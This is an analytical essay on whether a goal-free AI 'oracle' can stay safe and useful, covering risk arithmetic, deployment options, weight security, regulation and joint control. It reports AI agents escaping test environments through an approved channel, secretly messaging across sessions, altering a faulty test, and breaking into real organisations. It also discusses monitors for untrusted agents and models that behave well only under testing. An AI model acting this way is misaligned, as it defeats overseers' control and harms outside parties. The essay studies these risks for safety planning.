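An oracle can be far ahead of existing agents only if a system without goals can be that capable. Gwern doubts this, citing the delay when a human must approve each decision and the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By around 2007, the human partner's mistakes decided more and more games.

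Agents can also choose what to learn from, which can greatly improve how well they learn. Suppose a system has to find a new material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees. If it measures at random temperatures, it needs about a thousand measurements to get within a degree or so. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the range every time and needs only ten. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

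Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best oracle, because an agent can choose only to answer questions and so match the oracle whenever acting doesn't help. This is a fair point about ability, but an agent that could behave like an oracle may not choose to, so it is no substitute for one. Oracles can also gain some of the agent's advantage in learning. An ordinary program around a predictor can choose the next measurement, as Bengio's design allows, without anyone rewarding the predictor for the results.

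The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes nearly the opposite view. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he writes that someone driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no aims of its own. He thinks language models can supply intelligence to a person or another AI in the same way. Developers had spent the vast majority of GPT's training compute on teaching it to predict text, and comparatively little on adapting it afterwards. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from prediction, there is no reason to expect oracles to be less capable than agents.

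Developers have since changed how they train models, in a way that supports Gwern's argument. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a massive shift towards reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all its gains for 18 months came from later training. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) found the same trend at Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models.

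But all of this reinforcement learning started from a model that was already very good at prediction, so we can't tell how much of the final ability came from each. Ord himself thinks reinforcement learning is a poor use of computing power. He estimates, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, that developers need about 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model compute 100 times longer on each answer. Epoch AI calls the data behind such estimates thin. SemiAnalysis also says that OpenAI has fixed its problems with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so prediction may be contributing more again.

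If Gwern is right, the leak is a small problem, because outsiders will soon have better agents than any they could build from an oracle. Those agents will also make the oracle less useful to honest customers. If Barak is right, the oracle and whatever leaks from it will stay valuable, because its answers supply the part of an agent that is hardest to build. Barak expects a shared oracle to lead to many agents with competing goals rather than a single dominant one, but he says this might not be safer.

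### Good planners before good agents

Barak's view suggests that if excellent forecasts are available when someone builds the first persistent agent, it can plan well from the start. That would be worse than if every agent had to learn to plan for itself, because early self-taught agents would plan badly and people could learn from their failures before better ones arrived. AI researchers have a similar worry about computer chips, which could pile up until a new program suddenly runs on all of them.

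Some people conclude that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents appear while they are still weak. They are also suspicious of safety research that makes tools more reliable. A tool that improves from slightly below human level to human level doesn't help people much, because they could already plan that well, but it could greatly help an agent that couldn't.

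This conclusion was more natural before agents were on sale. The clumsy early agents have now arrived, and people can learn from their misbehaviour. The warning now applies only to the gap between the oracle and the best existing agents. Building better agents to close that gap reduces c but increases b. In the example of the far-ahead oracle, raising b from 10% to 12% while lowering c from 5% to 3% would leave the total risk almost unchanged, at 14.6% instead of 14.5%.

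### Would such a capable oracle remain a tool?

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think the example of a far-ahead oracle with no goals may be unrealistic. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book on AI, they argue that AIs become more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. They mention OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Companies also train agents deliberately, because customers want them.

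Soares gives a reason for this in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). The world constantly disrupts long plans, so a system that achieves distant goals has to keep finding new ways to reach them. He uses "wanting" to mean only this persistence and makes no claim about what the system feels.

A single answer isn't enough for a long project. In chess, nobody can write out in advance what to play against every possible reply, so a player who relies on an oracle has to consult it after each move. Likewise, a hospital looking for a cure would need new advice after every surprising result. People will therefore tend to use an oracle for long projects in the same sort of loop as the bicycle company, and that loop has the persistence that Soares describes.

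The oracle doesn't necessarily have a goal of its own, since the goal comes from the user's question. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, so o1's escape is weak evidence about a predictor trained without such rewards. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right even about such a predictor, the oracle itself is dangerous, and the leak is no longer its owner's main problem.

### Don't textbooks help people build agents too?

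The case against the oracle may also apply to textbooks and libraries. People use textbooks on reinforcement learning to build agents, and the author's scruples don't carry over to those agents. Libraries probably make the world very slightly more dangerous in the same way, but it would be absurd to close them. An oracle that knew only what is in textbooks and answered about as slowly as a librarian would deserve the same tolerance.

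But a textbook's author writes the same words for every reader, without knowing their situation. No book contains the twenty forecasts that the bicycle company needs this Monday. A consultant could supply them, but would take days and would notice the bribe on the list. Nor could a consultant ever label the 2 million actions that the company's student model needed for its training. An oracle could label them within hours if its owner allowed that many questions. And if the oracle is far ahead of human knowledge, some of its answers won't be in any book.

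Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much answers on demand add to written sources. They gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use language models and others only the internet. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The team had results from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and the beginners with language models did better than the experts on three of them.

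This is a large effect for people who could already look up almost anything. The language models also often did better alone than with a beginner in charge, which is relevant to Gwern's argument. But the participants did all the tasks on computers, and the gain could be much smaller in a laboratory, where success also depends on manual skill. It could also be smaller for a bare predictor, which can't explain a procedure to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

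### Using the answers for defence

Bengio's main proposal for dealing with other people's agents is to monitor them with the predictor's guardrail. He told Wiblin that a predictor could fairly soon improve the checks that companies already place around agents they don't trust. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor first estimates the benefits and possible harms.

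An oracle could also help with AI safety research. Bengio's most urgent request to AI companies is that they stop designing the next generation of AI with systems they can't trust, since a deceptive system might behave well only during testing. Researchers could instead ask an honest predictor, which would have no stake in the answer, how likely a proposed training method is to produce a model with hidden goals.

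If the oracle's answers remove a share d of the risk from other people's agents, that risk falls from b to b(1 − d), and the formula becomes

added risk = c × (1 − b(1 − d)) − b × d

The oracle reduces the total risk when d is greater than the odds of c divided by the odds of b, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). The table shows examples with invented numbers.

| Example | b | c | Added risk with no defensive use | d needed to break even |
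|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle no better than existing agents | 10% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 0.9% |
| Oracle far ahead | 10% | 5% | 4.5 points | 47% |
| Oracle far ahead, other agents very dangerous | 50% | 5% | 2.5 points | 5.3% |
| The same, and agents built from the oracle's answers also more dangerous | 50% | 25% | 12.5 points | 33% |

An ordinary oracle is worth having if it helps defenders even slightly. To be worth having, a far-ahead oracle would have to remove nearly half of the existing risk, unless that risk is already very high. Someone who expects other people's agents to be disastrous therefore has more reason to build an oracle, but less than the third row suggests. Whatever makes those agents so dangerous would probably also make agents built from the oracle's answers more dangerous, as in the last row.

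The size of d is hard to estimate. A monitor protects only the companies that install it, and one unmonitored agent may be enough to cause the disaster. Research findings also help both safety and misuse. A method that makes agents reliably follow instructions prevents accidents, but it also makes an agent more useful to someone who gives it harmful instructions.

The owner can use the oracle for defence without selling answers to everyone. Its staff could ask it where the grid's software is vulnerable, then give the grid's operators a fix without publishing the forecasts that led to it. They could also run monitors for other companies and return only a decision to allow or block. This could provide much of the defensive value with a much smaller leak, but the owner would give up most of the income and scientific benefit of a public oracle.

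### Who controls the oracle?

An owner who keeps the oracle's best answers private creates another danger. Gwern quotes Bostrom's warning that an oracle could give its operators a decisive advantage over everyone else, even if it works exactly as they intend. They would not need to build an agent, because loyal staff could carry out the oracle's advice.

Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the accident. He fears a dictatorship that could use AI to watch its opponents, sway public opinion and develop new weapons, and that would be much harder to remove than those of the twentieth century. An honest predictor would answer such a group's questions as accurately as anyone else's, so he treats the seizure of power as a separate problem that requires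 international agreements as well as safe designs.

Reducing either danger increases the other. If thousands of companies can question the oracle, one of them is more likely to build a harmful agent from its answers. Restricting access to the owner makes that less likely, but then nobody outside has forecasts good enough to see what the owner is planning.

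## Which assumptions would keep an oracle both safe and useful?

How much an oracle's owner has to take on trust depends on who can question the oracle and where its answers go. Six assumptions cover the ways an oracle could lead to an agent, and an inspector with enough access could discover if any of them were false.

1. The weights stay secure. This is false if anyone outside the owner's control can run the model.
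2. The operator doesn't convert the oracle. This is false if the operator's staff run a program that acts on the answers, train an agent on them, or approve every top-ranked action without really considering it.
3. Only vetted people see the answers. A single answer in the hands of someone who isn't on the list makes this false.
4. The answers stay out of other models' training data. A company could make this false by accident, by collecting web pages that quote them.
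5. Screening catches cumulative risk. The owner can test this by hiring a team to build an agent using only answers that passed the screening. If the team succeeds, the assumption is false.
6. Outsiders lack the computing power or the legal freedom to train a dangerous agent. This is false if someone can rent the chips and would break no law that anybody enforces.

An owner may not need all six assumptions. If outsiders couldn't train a dangerous student model, it would matter much less whether the answers reached their training data. But a scaffold like the bicycle program needs no training, so the last assumption doesn't make it safe to answer everyone's questions.

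The assumptions also have to hold for as long as the oracle is ahead of other systems. If a thief has a 2% chance of getting the weights in any year, the chance of theft over ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The owner can't undo a theft, whereas an operator who has begun to convert the oracle into an agent can still stop.

### A sealed institute

Suppose forty scientists work with the oracle in one building and publish only results they have confirmed by other means. They ask which of forty compounds is most likely to shrink a tumour, test the few it ranks highest in the laboratory, and publish the test results. Readers learn which compound works but never see the oracle's forecasts, so the bicycle company has none to compare on Monday. Anyone who trains a model on the scientists' papers gets a few hundred facts a year instead of millions of the oracle's judgements.

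The institute is useful only where people can check the results. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, shows that some results are much harder to check than others, even within one subject. An AI-discovered attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, runs in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and check whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest speed-up in attacking the cipher AES is much harder to confirm, even with a machine-checkable proof.

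Forecasts are even harder to test in time to use them. A central bank can't test what a rate rise will do to unemployment before deciding on one, and a hospital facing an epidemic can't wait years for a trial. The institute would therefore help a lot with medicine, engineering and mathematics, but very little with urgent decisions.

Screening is easiest here because, with 200 results a year, a panel could spend a day on each and read it alongside all the earlier ones. The panel would have to withhold some, because a result that the scientists could confirm and publish might be a better method of training agents.

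The panel can't control what the institute's staff do with the oracle's answers. The staff see every answer, and nobody outside would know if they built an agent. They wouldn't have to be malicious to do so. Bengio regards an agent made from his predictor as the next stage of the research, and the institute's director might come to agree with him.

### A monitored service for approved organisations

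A less restrictive owner could let 200 approved organisations ask their own questions, while monitoring what they ask. AI companies already limit access to risky abilities in a similar way. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned a broad release of its model Astra but said only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities at first.

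The central bank and the hospital could then have their answers the same day. But if each organisation lets 50 people read the answers, there are 10,000 readers. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing something on in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is 63%, compared with 0.4% for the institute's forty scientists.

The service could probably remain safe despite occasional leaks, since a single leaked answer is usually harmless. The greater danger is a customer who trains a student model on the answers or lets a program act on them, perhaps in good faith, like the hospital that chooses treatments based on forecasts.

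With so few customers, the owner can make access conditional on regular inspections of the software that reads the answers. Inspectors could cover 200 organisations, but not 200,000. They could find a scaffold, but the owner would still need a shared risk budget for all the answers.

### A public service

A public oracle would be the most useful. Patients could ask about their own illnesses, and small firms could get forecasts that only large ones can afford today. But its owner would no longer vet users, and would then have little hope of keeping answers out of training data, because people will post them online. Screening also works less well when anyone can open an account.

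The remaining assumption is that outsiders can't train a dangerous agent, but they might still build one by putting the oracle in a scaffold, which requires no training. A public service is easiest to justify if the oracle is no better than the agents already on sale, and so adds little risk, or if it publishes only a fixed list of forecasts.

| Deployment | What it is good for | Routes to an agent that remain | Assumption that carries the most weight |
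|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed institute | Medicine, engineering and mathematics, where people can test results before using them | Conversion by the staff, designs in published results, stolen weights | The operator doesn't convert the oracle |
| Monitored service | The same, plus urgent and private decisions by hospitals, banks and grid operators | A customer's scaffold, a small student model, designs, stolen weights | Screening catches cumulative risk |
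| Public service | Almost anyone's questions | All of them | Outsiders lack the computing power or legal freedom |

All three deployments need secure weights, because the owner's choice of customers no longer matters once a thief has them.

### How secure are model weights?

A limit on outgoing data protects an oracle better than it protects most AI systems. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A predictor that answers a million questions a day, at 100 bytes per answer, sends out only 100 megabytes a day. If hardware caps its only outgoing line at that rate, a thief who took over the whole line would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to copy the weights. Compressing each weight to half a byte would cut this to about 14 years and make the copy somewhat worse.

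A company that sends long texts to millions of people has to allow far more traffic, which makes it easier for a thief to hide stolen weights in it. Even so, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had begun to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit doesn't prevent an employee from physically stealing the disks.

This year's failures of isolation are a reason for caution. Lu and Bengio describe how OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in the attack on Hugging Face. The environment had one approved channel, a service called Artifactory that installed software packages and had limited internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in it and used it to reach the rest of the internet. They also used Artifactory to leave notes for agents in other test sessions, although OpenAI had meant the agents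 to work separately. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the wider investigation began only on 19 July.

Anthropic's agents were told in the instructions for three cybersecurity tests that they had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the machines online, so the agents could reach the internet without finding a flaw, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

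Lu and Bengio don't describe any theft of weights, and a predictor without goals wouldn't look for a way out. But a thief could use the same weaknesses from outside. One was the channel that the designers had approved, and the other was a setting that nobody had checked. An oracle also has an approved channel, and its owner shouldn't assume that only answers can pass through it.

Thieves are also getting better tools. OpenAI said Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

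Outsiders can't easily judge how well the leading companies have responded. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies secure and police themselves. For now, outsiders would largely have to take an oracle's owner's word that its weights are secure.

### Would a lack of computing power stop outsiders?

Probably not, if the outsider starts from an open model. A common estimate is that training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token of text. DeepSeek trained a student with 32 billion weights on 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, so one pass through the examples takes about

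6 × (32 × 10^9) × (800,000 × 5,000) ≈ 8 × 10^20 operations

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 operations a second on this sort of work. One chip would need about 22 days. Eight chips, which a builder can rent without attracting attention, would need less than three days.

Governments that regulate computing power have mostly focused on much larger projects. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 13,000 times as many as this one pass. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules repeatedly. These restrictions make it harder to train a leading model from scratch, but they hardly affect someone who needs eight chips for three days.

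Reinforcement learning after the imitation could take much more computing power, and so could running thousands of copies of the agent. Controls on computing power might therefore limit how capable the agents are or how many can run, but they wouldn't stop a company from training one and letting it run a bicycle business.

### Does the law forbid training on another model's answers?

The newest American rules are a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence", which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed at the end of September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord provides for four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and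 scrutiny by company boards. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules so far, though Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making it binding.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the accord now has deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways.

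None of these reported commitments restricts training an agent on another model's answers. They cover what the six companies do with their own models, and the person who builds an agent from an oracle's answers may not work for any of them. The audits could still be valuable if one of the six owned the oracle, because an external auditor could check whether the company was converting it into an agent.

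Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September, but Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. These bans depend on a system's traits, regardless of whose answers its builder used. They could make a dangerous student model illegal, but they wouldn't stop anyone from training a weaker one. They might also outlaw the oracle itself if it is as advanced as its owner hopes.

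The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these powers bans training on another model's answers. But the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of a model's training data, so a company that sold its student model in Europe might have to reveal where the examples came from.

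These powers would be easier to apply to a company that sells a student model than to one that only runs it in-house. They may be even harder to apply to research. In *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), The Next Web mentions lawyers who argue that the Act's research exemption covers even the tests from which the two companies' agents escaped.

An owner can forbid such training in its contracts, as commercial AI companies commonly do in their terms of service, and laws on fraud or trade secrets may also help in some cases. But a contract doesn't bind someone who finds the answers on a web page, and the owner has to discover the training before it can sue. A lawsuit would also do little to deter a builder in a country that won't enforce the judgment.

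### When two companies withheld their findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently tried to do the job a sealed institute's panel would have. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail the attack on HAWK and another on a simplified form of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Anthropic and OpenAI treated later findings very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks. Three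 days earlier, the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, and two other government offices had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that secrecy of this kind can last (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to repair their systems, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so slowing down legitimate research won't stop an adversary from making them. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts of this case support her. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and VandeHei reports that Google had also made faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent.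 If three companies can get that far in a few months, a fourth probably can too.

The announcement may even help the fourth, because it reveals that the mathematics of some current systems has weaknesses and that these don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. A searcher can use that to decide where to look.

Withholding the details still makes sense because the secret doesn't have to last long. The newer standards already exist, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, the weaknesses will matter much less. An oracle's owner would be in a worse position if the oracle discovered a much better way to train agents. The rest of the world would have no replacement to switch to, so there would be no date after which the secret was harmless.

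Goldwasser's argument applies best to general discoveries, which anyone can find. It applies less well to a forecast of how one company's sales would respond to a price cut on Monday, because a rival without a comparable oracle can't rediscover it. Keeping forecasts private, as the sealed institute does, could therefore work for a long time, but the institute's panel could only delay the spread of a dangerous general result.

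### Who would hold power over a sealed oracle?

In the United States, the NSA might be part of the answer. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause their work on breaking encryption, that it's unclear whether all of them did, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and mostly approves of it.

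The NSA could be a good inspector. According to VandeHei, it's the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. But it also breaks codes, so it would have its own uses for an oracle far ahead of everyone else's. The public may never hear that the operator has converted the oracle if the only people able to discover it work for a government that benefits.

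Secrecy also makes the weights less secure, because a rival gains more by stealing them when the owner shares less. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work on encryption. A government that suspects its rival of planning with a superhuman forecaster has a strong reason to steal the oracle or hurry to build its own.

Bengio told Wiblin that one or two companies or governments should not control very powerful AI. He suggested a treaty that a group of countries could start and others could join. Its members would promise to develop advanced AI safely, to share the benefits, and not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily.

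Strict rules for shared control make the oracle less useful. Suppose five countries vote on each question. Each has a 20% chance of approving a request to convert the oracle into an agent, and a 90% chance of approving an ordinary scientific question. For simplicity, assume they vote independently.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving a conversion | Chance of approving an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
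| 1 (a single owner) | 20% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

The first row assumes that one country decides alone. Requiring a majority of the five countries is both safer and more useful. Requiring all five to agree makes a conversion very unlikely, but it blocks about four in ten ordinary questions. Allies may not vote independently, and a country that expects a war may be much more willing to approve a conversion than it was in peacetime.

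Votes also bind the members only while the building is under joint control. The country where it stands could send in soldiers, take the weights and ask the oracle whatever it liked. The members could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among themselves. But to answer any question, somebody has to decrypt the weights on a computer, and that computer has to be in some country's territory.
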